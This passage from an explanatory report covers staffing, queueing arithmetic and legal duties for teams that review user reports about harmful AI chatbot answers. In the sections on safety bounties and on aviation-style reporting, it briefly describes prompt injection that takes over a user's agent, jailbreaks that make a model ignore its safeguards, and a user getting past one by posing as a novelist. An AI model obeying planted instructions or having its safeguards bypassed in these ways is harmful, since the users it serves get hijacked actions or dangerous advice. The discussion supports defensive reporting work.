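| Cases left after automation closes 70% | 4,800 × 0.3 | 1,440 |
| Review time needed | 1,440 × 6 minutes | 144 hours |
| Reviewers needed with nothing to spare | 144 ÷ 5 productive hours | 28.8 |
| Capacity of 34 reviewers | 34 × 50 cases each | 1,700 cases |
| Utilisation | 1,440 ÷ 1,700 | 85% |

The team can finish 260 more cases a day than it receives, but it needs 34 people at work every day of the week. If each person works five days a week and loses 15% of their shifts to holidays, illness and training, the company has to employ 56 people.

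A manager could also get the six-minute average wrong by watching a few typical cases and missing the long ones, such as the parent's, in which the reviewer has to read 60 turns of conversation. If 95% of cases take six minutes and 5% take an hour, the average is 8.7 minutes. Capacity then falls to about 1,170 cases a day, and a team that seemed to have spare capacity falls behind by about 270 cases a day.

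The share of clusters that software closes matters almost as much. If it falls from 70% to 65%, reviewers receive 1,680 cases and have almost no spare capacity. At 60%, they receive 1,920 and can't keep up. A company that switches off part of its automation after finding errors therefore needs extra reviewers the same day.

### Why waits grow sharply near full use

A specialist who has nothing to do on a quiet morning can't save that time for the four cases that arrive after lunch. The closer the specialist's workload is to the maximum, the fewer quiet periods they have for catching up.

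For one person whose cases arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard formula gives the average wait before work starts on a case. With u for utilisation, it is handling time × u / (1 − u). Suppose a child-protection specialist needs an hour per case on average:

| Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 9 hours |
| 95% | 19 hours |

The 19 hours are working hours, so at five productive hours a day they take nearly four days. The ladder allows the specialist one hour for a case in which someone may be in danger. To meet that deadline, the specialist must either have a lot of free time or drop other work when an emergency comes in, and a manager shouldn't treat that free time as waste.

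Random variation in arrivals causes much less delay when reviewers share a queue. If any of the 34 reviewers can take the next case, one is usually free soon, and at 85% utilisation the average wait is under half a minute if cases arrive at a steady average rate during the shift. Splitting the same people into separate queues by language or subject brings back some of the delay that occurs with a single specialist. A large team is mainly at risk from surges that last for days.

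### Three bad days

Suppose cases rise fivefold for three days. Reviewers receive 7,200 a day and finish 1,700, so the backlog grows by 5,500 a day and reaches 16,500. When arrivals return to normal, the team has spare capacity for only 260 cases a day, so clearing the backlog takes about 63 days.

No single case has to wait that long. If the team reads cases in order, one that arrives at the end of the third day waits 9.7 days (16,500 cases divided by 1,700 a day). Over the whole episode, the backlog averages 8,250 cases and an average of 1,700 arrive each day, so by Little's law the average wait is just under five days.

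The number of reviewers makes a startling difference to the recovery:

| Reviewers | Normal utilisation | Backlog after three days | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 99% | 17,250 | 1,725 |
| 30 | 96% | 17,100 | 285 |
| 32 | 90% | 16,800 | 105 |
| 34 | 85% | 16,500 | 63 |
| 40 | 72% | 15,600 | 28 |
| 50 | 58% | 14,100 | 13 |

A surge of 7,200 cases a day leaves a team of 29 reviewers with almost the same backlog as a team of 34, because neither can handle close to that many. The larger team clears the backlog faster, while the team of 29 would need almost five years to catch up. On ordinary days the smaller team looks more efficient, and nobody notices the problem until the first surge.

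Ranking reports by urgency helps the team read urgent cases the day they arrive, up to a limit. If one case in ten is urgent, 720 urgent cases arrive on each bad day. The team can read them all that day, along with 980 of the other 6,480. Once urgent cases exceed about 24% of the surge, even a perfect ranking leaves some of them until the next day.

### What each remedy buys

The next table applies four remedies to the original team of 34, each from the first day of the surge.

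| Remedy | Normal arrivals | Daily capacity | Backlog after three days | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,440 | 1,700 | 16,500 | 63 |
| Grouping that leaves a sixth fewer cases | 1,200 | 1,700 | 12,900 | 26 |
| 20 more trained reviewers | 1,440 | 2,700 | 13,500 | 11 |
| Five-minute reviews | 1,440 | 2,040 | 15,480 | 26 |
| Closing the lowest-ranked 20% unread | 1,152 | 1,700 | 12,180 | 22 |
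| All four | 960 | 3,240 | 4,680 | 2 |

Grouping reports better has the fewest drawbacks, as long as it doesn't merge cases that need different answers. It will help far more with a surge of forwarded clips than with a surge of private conversations.

Extra reviewers help most, but the table's figures apply only if they are ready on the first morning. If the company hires them when the surge ends and trains them for two weeks, clearing the backlog takes about 24 days, even if the training takes no time from the existing team. Borrowing people who reviewed reports in an earlier job is much faster, so a team should keep a list of them and let them practise on closed cases every few months.

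A team can also bring in contractors, but they would be reading people's private conversations. The EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data must inform users, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). A company should decide what to tell users before it needs contractors.

Cutting a review from six minutes to five shortens the time to clear the backlog as much as having a sixth fewer cases. But hurried reviewers may make mistakes that send cases back for another review. If one closed case in ten comes back, clearing the backlog takes 41 days instead of 26. It is safer to shorten the work around the judgement, for instance by having software fetch the log, highlight the disputed answer and draft the reply.

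AI already speeds up some of this work. OpenAI says its operations teams now produce launch reports in minutes instead of days, using a tool it built to analyse customer feedback. The company is describing its own product, and summarising thousands of complaints is a different task from deciding whether one child is at risk. Still, a manager who learns on the first day what caused a surge in reports can choose the right remedy sooner.

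Closing low-risk cases unread is the quickest remedy to start but the hardest to defend. In this example, the team would close about 10,700 cases unread before it caught up. If one in 200 of those involved something serious, about 54 people would get no help. The team should therefore read a random sample of the closed cases, reopen any that the reporter challenges, and tell reporters when nobody has read their report.

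A fifth remedy is to prevent cases. If one flaw causes a tenth of the cases on a normal day and engineers fix it, spare capacity rises from 260 to 404 cases a day and the original backlog clears in 41 days. Rijo describes a rule under which ChatGPT can end chats fixated on violence. The rule may reduce the number of conversations that need review, although a user who is cut off could complain or move to another product.

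### What companies have published about their workload

Tiplines staffed by people have struggled with volumes much smaller than 12,000 a day. Checkpoint averaged about 1,300 messages a day. At two minutes a reply, answering each of Comprova's 105,000 claims would have taken 3,500 hours, or 700 days for one person with five productive hours a day.

AI companies publish more about their enforcement than about their queues. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives these figures for the first half of 2026:

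| | Total | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 11.4 million | about 63,000 |
| Appeals against bans | 398,000 | about 2,200 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 42,000 | about 230 |

People can't have made most of these decisions individually. At one minute per ban, Anthropic would need 210 reviewers working five productive hours each, every day. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says it detects violations with classifiers built on its own Claude models, several of which can run at once during a conversation.

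The number of bans is a poor measure of harm because it includes people who broke the rules on which countries can use Claude. The appeals are more useful for estimating capacity. At six minutes each, they would occupy 44 reviewers a day, more than the whole team in the worked example. Every 1,000 automated bans lead to about 35 appeals, which take three and a half hours to review, so a company that makes its detection more sensitive also needs enough reviewers to handle the additional appeals.

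About 11% of appeals succeeded. The error rate for all bans could be lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, or higher, since some people who were wrongly banned will open an account elsewhere instead of appealing.

Anthropic sent 15,079 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the same six months. Software had matched a file to known abuse material in 12,614 of them (84%), and a classifier that looks for new material had flagged another 2,018. Only 193, about one a day, concerned grooming, trafficking, imminent risk to a child and similar cases. Those probably need the most thought, and a manager who planned staffing from the average case would allow too little time for them.

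### How to read OpenAI's EU figures

None of these figures shows how long a member of the public waits. EU law comes closer, because the Digital Services Act requires companies to publish how many notices of illegal content they receive and the median time they take to act. OpenAI publishes its figures in data tables, and OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how it compiled them. Four details affect what the tables mean:

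- A category's median time is the median of its subcategories' medians, and the number of notices in each subcategory makes no difference.
- "0 hours" means between one and 30 minutes.
- A category with a single notice shows "N/A" in place of a time.
- The tables sort notices by the category the reporter chose, even if the reviewer later decided that another one applied.

Taking the median of the subcategory medians can badly distort a category's published figure. For example, a category might have one subcategory with 900 notices and a median of one hour, another with 20 notices and a median of 30 hours, and a third with ten notices and a median of 50 hours. The published median for the category would be 30 hours, although about half of all the notices took an hour or less. If the large subcategory were the slow one, the published figure would make the company look much faster than it was.

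Little's law uses the average wait, so even a correctly weighted median can't be substituted for it. If 90% of notices take half an hour and the rest take 30 days, the median is half an hour but the average is about three days. Outsiders therefore can't calculate OpenAI's backlog from its notice counts and medians. To check whether a team is keeping up, a regulator could ask for the number of open cases at the end of each month and the time within which the company closed 95% of cases.

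The tables also cover several services, including ChatGPT, its search feature, a catalogue of custom chatbots, a developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. A notice about a forum post may take seconds to judge, while one about a long conversation may take much longer.

A small test suggests that some reports get no answer. In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, opened a ChatGPT account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They held two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders, and reported the 20 most harmful answers one by one through OpenAI's form. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of them, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. All 20 reports came from one account on one day, so the test can't reliably show how often OpenAI responds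 across the whole service. A missing reply also doesn't prove that nobody read the report, although a child or parent waiting for help couldn't tell whether anyone had.

### OpenAI's small review team

In 2025, OpenAI said a small team reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to hurt others, and that the team could block accounts, according to heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a late-2026 investigation, describes "a tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and "cannot keep up" with the disturbing content.

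Reading one million messages at ten seconds each takes about 2,800 hours. Ten people with five productive hours a day would need 56 working days. By then, any warning in the first day's messages would be nearly three months old. Hiring a few more people wouldn't be enough. The company would have to send the group far fewer messages, which means relying more on the classifiers that choose them and accepting the emergencies they miss.

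More conversations might deserve attention than are reported. More than a million users a week were talking to ChatGPT about suicide, according to 2025 OpenAI data cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*. If a reviewer spent six minutes on one conversation for each of those users, the company would need about 4,000 reviewers. Most of these conversations probably don't require staff to act, and many users would object to a stranger reading them. A parent's report is valuable partly because staff then know which conversation to review.

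Teams also leave out whole kinds of harm by not searching for them, which can make a queue look short. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, influence operations and child abuse material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

OpenAI reportedly pays hundreds of contractors, far more people than it has on its safety review team, to read real ChatGPT conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that this work is meant to improve the company's models. Reading for quality takes different training from judging a threat, so OpenAI couldn't just move these contractors to the safety queue. Still, hiring so many readers suggests that the small size of the review team is at least partly a choice about priorities. A company could train some of these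 contractors in advance to help when reports surge.

### When a scandal sends everyone to the form

In January 2026 a scandal broke over Grok, the AI chatbot built into the social network X, because users had been getting it to turn ordinary photographs of women, and some of children, into sexualised pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. A few days later X said it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

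Three million images in 11 days is about 270,000 a day. If one image in 1,000 leads to a report, 270 reports arrive each day, which would add little to the workload of the team in the worked example. If one in 50 does, about 5,500 arrive, most of them serious. Nobody could have predicted which rate was closer, because it depends on how many victims find out, how many strangers report on their behalf and how prominently the news covers the story. The reports are also split among the platform, regulators, hotlines and police, so no single body sees the total.

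All the pictures come from one feature, so engineers can group the reports into a single case and stop new pictures by switching the feature off. But someone still has to find and remove each victim's picture separately, since a fingerprint of one person's edited photograph won't match another person's. A team facing a similar scandal should ask for the feature to be switched off on the first day, because each day of delay adds cases that reviewers can only settle one at a time.

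News coverage may also bring in reports of older or unrelated harms. Some people who first learn of the reporting form from the news will report a picture from last year or from another company's product. These extra reports continue after the original fault is gone, so a manager who sends surge staff home when the coverage stops may do so too early.

### Machine-written reports

Reports that follow a scandal concern real events, but teams also spend time on invalid reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl, wrote in July 2025 that it was receiving about two security reports a week and that only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours.

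Even two reports a week can be a heavy load. At those rates, each report takes between 1.5 and 12 hours of people's time, and the team spends between 30 and 240 hours for each genuine flaw it finds. Some of the people involved had only about three hours a week for curl, so one well-written fake could use up all the time a volunteer had that week.

Curl stopped paying for reports, which removed the reward for sending in guesses. Report quality later rose, but AI tools were also improving, so it is hard to say how much ending the payments contributed. The workload remained substantial because a true report needs a fix, a test and a public notice, while a false one only has to be disproved. Better AI-written reports can therefore take more of a team's time than bad ones, although that time is much better spent.

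A public channel usually pays nothing for reports, so it can't use curl's remedy of ending payments. It is also easy to overload. The team in the worked example can take on 260 extra cases a day. If automation closes 70% of incoming reports, a person with a language model and a script could use up a day's spare capacity in an afternoon by sending about 870 convincing reports, each different enough to form its own cluster.

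An AI company can have software check these reports against its logs and put any that don't match lower in the queue, unless they mention present danger. An independent body will have to limit how many reports each sender can file. This may also block a charity that reports for many victims, but giving known organisations separate accounts would avoid that.

### Disturbing material as a limit on capacity

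The calculations so far assume that a reviewer can spend all five productive hours on any kind of report, but nobody should spend all of them on suicide notes or pictures of abused children. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) investigated people who labelled text to make ChatGPT less toxic. Workers said that they read between 150 and 250 disturbing passages a day, often well beyond their assigned hours, and some described the job as torture. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, reportedly offered counselling, but Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health* reports that the distress lasted.

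The Kenyan workers were training a filter, and their material had a higher concentration of harmful text than an ordinary queue of public reports would. Their experience is still a reason not to rely on counselling while leaving reviewers' daily exposure to such text unchanged. Reading chats for a living is intimate work even when the text is less extreme. A former chat reader, called Sarah in the Pulitzer Center investigation, felt as if she were reading people's diaries.

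Limiting reviewers' exposure to severe material gives the team a separate, usually much smaller, capacity for severe cases. Suppose each reviewer spends at most two hours a day on them. At six minutes a case, 34 reviewers can read 680 severe cases a day. On a normal day, a tenth of the 1,440 cases are severe, so the team can read them all. If a three-day surge like the Grok scandal brought 7,200 cases a day, 60% of them severe, the team would receive 4,320 severe cases a day. The severe backlog would reach about 10,900 and take 20 days to clear.

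Without the limit, the same team could read severe cases all day and clear them about five days after the surge. The limit therefore delays help for victims by up to two weeks, and managers will be tempted to lift it when the material is at its worst. But lifting it can also reduce capacity if reviewers resign. If two of the 34 left, clearing the original 16,500-case surge would take 105 days instead of 63, and replacements need training before they can help.

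Staff must also spend some of their limited hours on the reports that companies are legally required to file. OpenAI files about 700 child-safety reports a day. If a person spent six minutes on each, 14 reviewers could handle them by looking at such material all day. If each reviewer were limited to two hours a day, the company would need 35.

A team can handle more severe reports without exposing anyone to more disturbing material by reducing what reviewers have to look at. Software can match copies of an image that a reviewer has already judged, so nobody has to see it again. It can also show images small, blurred and in grey until the reviewer asks for more, and mute videos. Reviewers can often decide from the text of the conversation without opening the image. A team can also add people who have agreed to handle severe material to its list of trained surge staff, since a borrowed engineer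 who is willing to sort complaints about tone may reasonably refuse to view such material.

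## Why people report, why they stop, and what reply they get

People report for different reasons, and each reason suits a different channel. A company pays its reviewers, but the parent fills in the form unpaid. On the night of the incident, the parent wants help for their daughter. A week later they may want to protect other people's children, and a month later they may want the company to answer for what happened. Other reporters want money or public credit.

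| What the reporter wants | Channel that suits | What drives them away |
|---|---|---|
| Help now | A flag or form that asks about danger, with staff on call | An automatic reply that promises an answer in days |
| To protect others | A flag in the product, or a tipline | Never hearing whether anything changed |
| Money | A bounty with a clear scope | Refusals without a reason |
| Credit | A disclosure process that names the finder and sets a publication date | An open-ended duty of secrecy |
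| To see someone punished | A regulator's complaint form | A company that judges its own case |

Many people who flag social-media posts do so to protect others. Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023), in *Cleaning Up the Streets*, interviewed 25 people who had flagged something within the past month. More than half thought that every user has a duty to flag, and one compared it to picking plastic bottles off the street. They relied on their own sense of right and wrong, and few had read the platform's rules. The paper also cites a study of Taylor Swift fans who reported sexual deepfakes of the singer because they felt responsible for her. Strangers may therefore report a deepfake on the victim's behalf, and some of them may know only what the picture shows.

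The tone of a report is a poor guide to whether it is true, because anger produces both good and bad reports. Zhang and colleagues cite research on games in which players flagged teammates they blamed for a defeat, but a parent whose child has received advice on self-harm will be furious too. The form can first ask what happened, then tell people who want a penalty which authority can impose one.

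### What silence does to later reports

Many of the interviewees' complaints were about what happened after they flagged something. Some received a message promising action and found the post still up a week or more later. Others heard nothing and kept going back to check. Three saw a post vanish from their own feed and assumed the platform had removed it. People who felt ignored said they had become less likely to flag again.

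An acknowledgement can backfire if it promises too much. A team cannot safely promise "We will take action" before reading the report, but it can say "A person will read this by Tuesday" and plan for that. Interviewees suggested something like parcel tracking, with a confirmation, the current stage and the final decision. One also wanted to know which steps software handled and which a person handled.

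Some people had started to flag only what they expected the platform to remove. One woman did not flag a post that accused a sexual-assault victim of lying, because she thought Twitter would treat it as an opinion. If chatbot users do the same, a company that ignores one kind of harm will receive fewer reports of it, and may conclude that the problem is going away.

The interviews can't show how large this effect is. The researchers recruited only people who still flagged, which excluded anyone who had given up completely, and they deliberately favoured people from groups that face more abuse online. Several participants also still trusted flagging even though they never learned the outcome.

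A company could run an experiment to measure whether hearing the outcome makes people more likely to report again. Everyone who reports danger would get a full reply, and a random half of the other reporters would also hear the outcome. If 20% of those who didn't hear the outcome reported again within six months, the company would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. A company that receives 12,000 reports a day, like the one in the last section's example, could enrol enough people in a day.

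### How much harm goes unreported

The best-known estimate of under-reporting comes from drug safety. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that measured what share of the side effects detected by doctors and hospitals went unreported. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, according to the summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

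Applying the 94% to AI would give a very uncertain estimate of total harms. If only 6% of harms lead to a report, 100 reports imply about 1,670 harms. With the other two figures, the same 100 reports imply between about 560 and 5,000 harms, and a quarter of the estimates lie below that range and a quarter above it.

Reporting rates also vary greatly by type of reaction. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a more recent review, cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin disease reached the national monitoring programme. In a single-centre Australian study, staff had reported the reactions of 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs, and of 47.5% of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a dangerous allergic reaction.

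Surveys can overstate how reliably people report. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 82 of 132 health professionals (62%) said they had always reported suspected reactions. But 43 of those 82 had never reported one, apparently because they had never noticed one. Excluding those 43, 50 of the remaining 89 respondents (56%) had left at least one reaction unreported. A survey of chatbot users would have the same weakness, because people who never recognised a harmful answer would say they report every one they see.

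One simple reason for under-reporting is that people don't know how to report. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) found that, on average, about a third of health professionals in Ethiopian studies did not know how to report a drug reaction. Ordinary chatbot users, who have had no training in reporting, may be even less likely to know how.

The number of reports can also rise without anyone knowing why. Reports to the US Food and Drug Administration of serious drug reactions grew 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. Drugs may have become more dangerous, or people may have become more willing to report.

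Hazell and Shakir's figure mostly describes reporting by trained professionals who had already spotted a problem, and the researchers could compare reports with medical records. Nobody has a similar count of harmful chatbot answers. A single rate for all AI harms could also hide differences between them. Under-reporting may be worse than in medicine when the only witness believes the advice, and milder for annoying answers that anyone can flag in seconds.

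A company can estimate the reporting rate for each kind of harm in its own product by sampling its conversation logs. Suppose reviewers find 200 harmful answers of one kind, and users had reported four of them. The estimated rate is 2%, but with so few reports the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. Each report would then represent between 20 and 180 harmful answers.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

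In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident, but their company had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots had good reason not to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports.

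The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System collects the reporter's name and contact details on a detachable strip of the form. NASA's analysts can phone the reporter with questions, and afterwards they send the strip back and keep no record of the name. Reports of crimes and accidents don't get this protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities.

The returned strip is valuable to the pilot. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will normally waive the fine or suspension on these conditions:

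- The pilot filed the report within ten days.
- The breach was not deliberate.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in breach during the past five years.

The FAA can still record the breach. Pilots therefore report partly to protect themselves, which probably explains the system's two million reports better than public spirit alone.

| Feature | AI users | Company staff | Outside researchers |
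|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver separate from the regulator | Little need; many users want a regulator to know. Independence from the company matters more | Strong need, since a report may expose their employer to fines | Useful when one flaw affects several companies |
| Removal of names | Protects users in shared records, but prevents a reply if it comes too early | Often too weak, because few people could have known the facts | Unwelcome to those who want credit |
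| Limited protection from penalties | Matters to users who broke the rules themselves | Has to bind the employer, which the FAA's promise does not | Matters a great deal, because companies can ban or sue them |

NASA's order of work would suit AI users well. The team should keep the parent's contact details until the case closes, because the parent needs a reply, and remove them before the report goes into any shared database.

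The protection from penalties would help a smaller but important group, users who got past a safeguard themselves. A teenager might do this by claiming to be a novelist, and then receive advice that frightens them. If reporting it could get their account suspended, they will probably keep quiet, and the company won't learn how they did it. A company could copy the ten-day rule and promise not to suspend users who bypass a safeguard and promptly report what happened. It would need exceptions for people who meant to harm someone and for child sexual abuse material.

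The aviation model helps staff less than it seems to, because an engineer's main fear is losing their job, and a regulator's promise not to fine anybody wouldn't prevent that. A ban on retaliation, such as the one that now protects AI insiders under EU law, addresses that fear more directly. Removing the engineer's name from a report may do little to hide who made it if only five people had seen the test result.

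### What safety bounties pay for

A bounty hunter will ask first what the company pays for. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened to the public in March covers three areas:

- Agents that do harm. One example is prompt injection, in which text planted by an attacker takes over a user's agent. It must work at least half the time.
- Leaks of proprietary information, including information about the models' reasoning.
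- Ways round account controls, such as evading a ban.

According to SecurityWeek, rewards go up to $7,500 for severe problems that the finder can reproduce consistently and explain how to fix, but the company decides whether to pay and how much. The programme excludes jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and answers that break content rules without a demonstrable effect on safety.

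A separate private programme pays for the most dangerous jailbreaks. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety challenge. Researchers must apply, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement protects the public by keeping the jailbreak secret, but a researcher who finds that it also works on a competitor's model may need permission to warn the competitor.

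The parent's report fits neither programme well. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix. But a rare harmful answer isn't consistently reproducible, even if many people receive it. Requiring reproducibility for payment is sensible because it prevents arguments over what happened. But reproducibility is a bad measure of how many people a flaw hurts, so a company shouldn't expect its bounty to find the flaws its users encounter.

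Payment also makes weak reports worth sending. Suppose software can write a plausible report for $1, and one in 100 earns $1,000. Each report brings in $10 on average, so the sender profits even though 99 out of 100 are worthless. If the company spends three hours reviewing each one, it spends 300 hours for every reward it pays. Ending payments, as curl did, removes this incentive but also turns away professionals who make a living from such work.

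A refundable deposit could discourage baseless reports while keeping the reward. If senders lost $20 for every baseless report, the sender in this example would lose about $11 on average instead of gaining $9. The deposit would be hardest on researchers without much money, so a company could waive it for people with one confirmed finding, and the parent should not be asked for a deposit at all.

### Legal protection for researchers

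Payment does little for a researcher who loses their account or gets sued, and many AI companies' terms discourage outsiders from probing their models. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal to protect people who test in good faith, with a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical safe harbour against account bans. In return, researchers would have to avoid harming users, respect privacy and responsibly report what they find. The group behind the proposal also called for standard flaw reports and a centre to route them.

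A software company took little risk by promising to protect people who looked for security holes, because their tests seldom resembled ordinary abuse. Testing a chatbot's safeguards, however, often means asking for exactly what a criminal would ask for, so a company that protected everyone who later said "I was testing" would protect criminals too. Researchers could register an account and a research plan beforehand, which would make them easier to distinguish from criminals. Some would object that the company would then know who is testing and what they are looking for, and could treat those accounts differently.

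A company's promise also binds only that company. A prosecutor can still charge a researcher who generates illegal images, and a person whose data a test exposed can still sue. Someone outside the company should decide disputes over whether a researcher acted in good faith, since the company may have an interest in discrediting an embarrassing finding.

### What EU law owes the reporter

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people who report illegal content a sequence of rights, summarised here from the text published by the Council of the European Union.

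| Step | What the provider must do | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt (Article 16) | Confirm that it has the notice, without undue delay, if the sender gave contact details | Hosting services |
| Decision (Article 16) | Tell the sender what it decided, how to challenge the decision and whether software made it | Hosting services |
| Reasons (Article 17) | Explain any restriction to the user whose content or account it affects | Hosting services |
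| Complaint (Article 20) | Let either side challenge the decision free of charge for at least six months, and answer with reasons | Online platforms, except small ones |
| Misuse (Article 23) | After a warning, stop processing notices for a time from people who often send clearly baseless ones | Online platforms, except small ones |

A hosting service stores information that users provide. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads the information to the public at a user's request.

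Someone who reports a post has a weaker right to reasons than the person whose post is removed. Article 16 entitles the sender of a notice to be told the decision and how to challenge it, but they are entitled to a reasoned answer only if they complain under Article 20. Qualified staff must supervise that answer, so it can't be left to software alone. A sender who is still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body, which normally decides within 90 days but can't force the platform to comply.

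The DSA also gives people who send notices some protection from the retaliation that a few of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees feared. The provider may tell the user whose content was reported who sent the notice only where strictly necessary. People reporting child sexual abuse offences don't have to give a name.

None of these steps has a fixed deadline. "Without undue delay" could reasonably mean minutes for an automatic receipt and weeks for a difficult decision.

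### Whether the EU rules reach a private conversation

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can answer users' queries, including by searching the web. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU, more than four times the 45 million threshold.

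The designation brings duties, starting in January 2027, to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but it does not by itself give the parent a right to a reply. The duties in Articles 16 and 20 depend on whether a service is also a hosting service or an online platform, and lawyers disagree about that.

The narrowest reading of the designation covers web searches but excludes most conversation. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* gives the example of an election, where a request for the list of candidates would fall under the DSA but a chat about whom to vote for might not. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have brought content-moderation duties, but it might also have given OpenAI the liability shield meant for companies that only host other people's words, even though ChatGPT writes its own text.

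Before the designation, some scholars doubted that the DSA applied to ChatGPT at all. Joan Barata told Jahangir (2025), in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, that ChatGPT did not seem to belong in any of the law's three main categories, including hosting. Another legal scholar, Marco Bassini, notes in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the designation refers simply to "ChatGPT", although the user count came from its search feature. He considers it unsettled whether the Commission will apply the law to the search features or to the whole service.

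Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue for a hybrid classification of ChatGPT. They regard search engines as hosting services and say that ChatGPT hosts users' prompts and their instructions for custom chatbots, since users provide both and want them stored. A custom chatbot that anyone can find in the public catalogue would also make ChatGPT an online platform. But they accept that the model's answers don't meet the definition of hosting, because the user didn't provide them. The parent's report concerns one of those answers. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) also supports treating ChatGPT as a hosting service, because it stores users' feedback to personalise results, but storing feedback doesn't turn ChatGPT's answers into users' content either.

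Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest another way the DSA might cover the conversations. Article 34 requires a designated company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they think the chat function may be one such system. Article 35 lists possible remedies, including tools that help children signal abuse and faster handling of notices. Bassini suggests that the Commission could require emergency mechanisms for users at immediate risk. If these readings prevail, the parent may get a better reporting channel, but still no personal right to an answer.

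Article 16 is also limited to content that the sender considers illegal, and advice on self-harm may be dangerous without breaking any law. The notice should give the content's exact location, so the parent would need a shared link. They could then argue that the child's account is storing and showing the conversation at a user's request. No court seems to have decided whether that is enough. The argument for a right to a reply is much stronger when someone reports a public custom chatbot.

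OpenAI already does more than the narrowest reading requires. It offers a form for Article 16 notices and doesn't limit its EU transparency report to search. Article 12 applies on any reading that treats ChatGPT as a search engine. It requires a contact point that lets users choose a means of communication that doesn't rely only on automated tools. OpenAI names an AI chat interface as its contact point and also lists a phone number. A company can avoid the legal argument by giving every reporter a receipt, a decision and a way to challenge that decision.

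### The US 48-hour rule for intimate images

US law sets a firm deadline for removing sexual deepfakes, which the DSA does not. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, a platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request if the person shown didn't consent to its publication. The Act covers both real and AI-made images, and platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for handling requests. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

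The person shown in the image, or someone acting for them, has to sign the request, say where the image is, state in good faith that it was published without consent, and give contact details. In the school deepfake case, the pupil's parents could file a request with each social network where the picture appears. A classmate who saw the picture could file one only if the family authorised them.

The rule applies mainly to public services built around users' posts. It probably doesn't cover a private image generator that shows a picture only to the person who asked for it, so the pupil can have the copies removed without the generator's developer hearing about the flaw. The Act also doesn't require the platform to explain a refusal.

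Reports with a 48-hour limit need their own queue, because in the three-day surge described earlier, a team that read cases in order took almost ten days to reach the last ones.

### False reports in bulk

People can use a reporting system to silence or punish others. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of Chinese celebrities' fans who coordinated reports on the social network Weibo to get critical posts removed. One of their interviewees had seen hostile groups get colleagues' accounts suspended by reporting them for spam. Another admitted that he might flag a post without looking at it if a friend asked.

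A reporting campaign against a chatbot might try to get a custom chatbot removed, get a rival's account closed, or make the model refuse to discuss a religion or a medical treatment. It could also bury real reports. The first defence is never to let the number of reports trigger a penalty or a change to the model. One reviewer should read the disputed answer and decide for the whole cluster of reports, so that 5,000 copies of the same complaint count no more than one.

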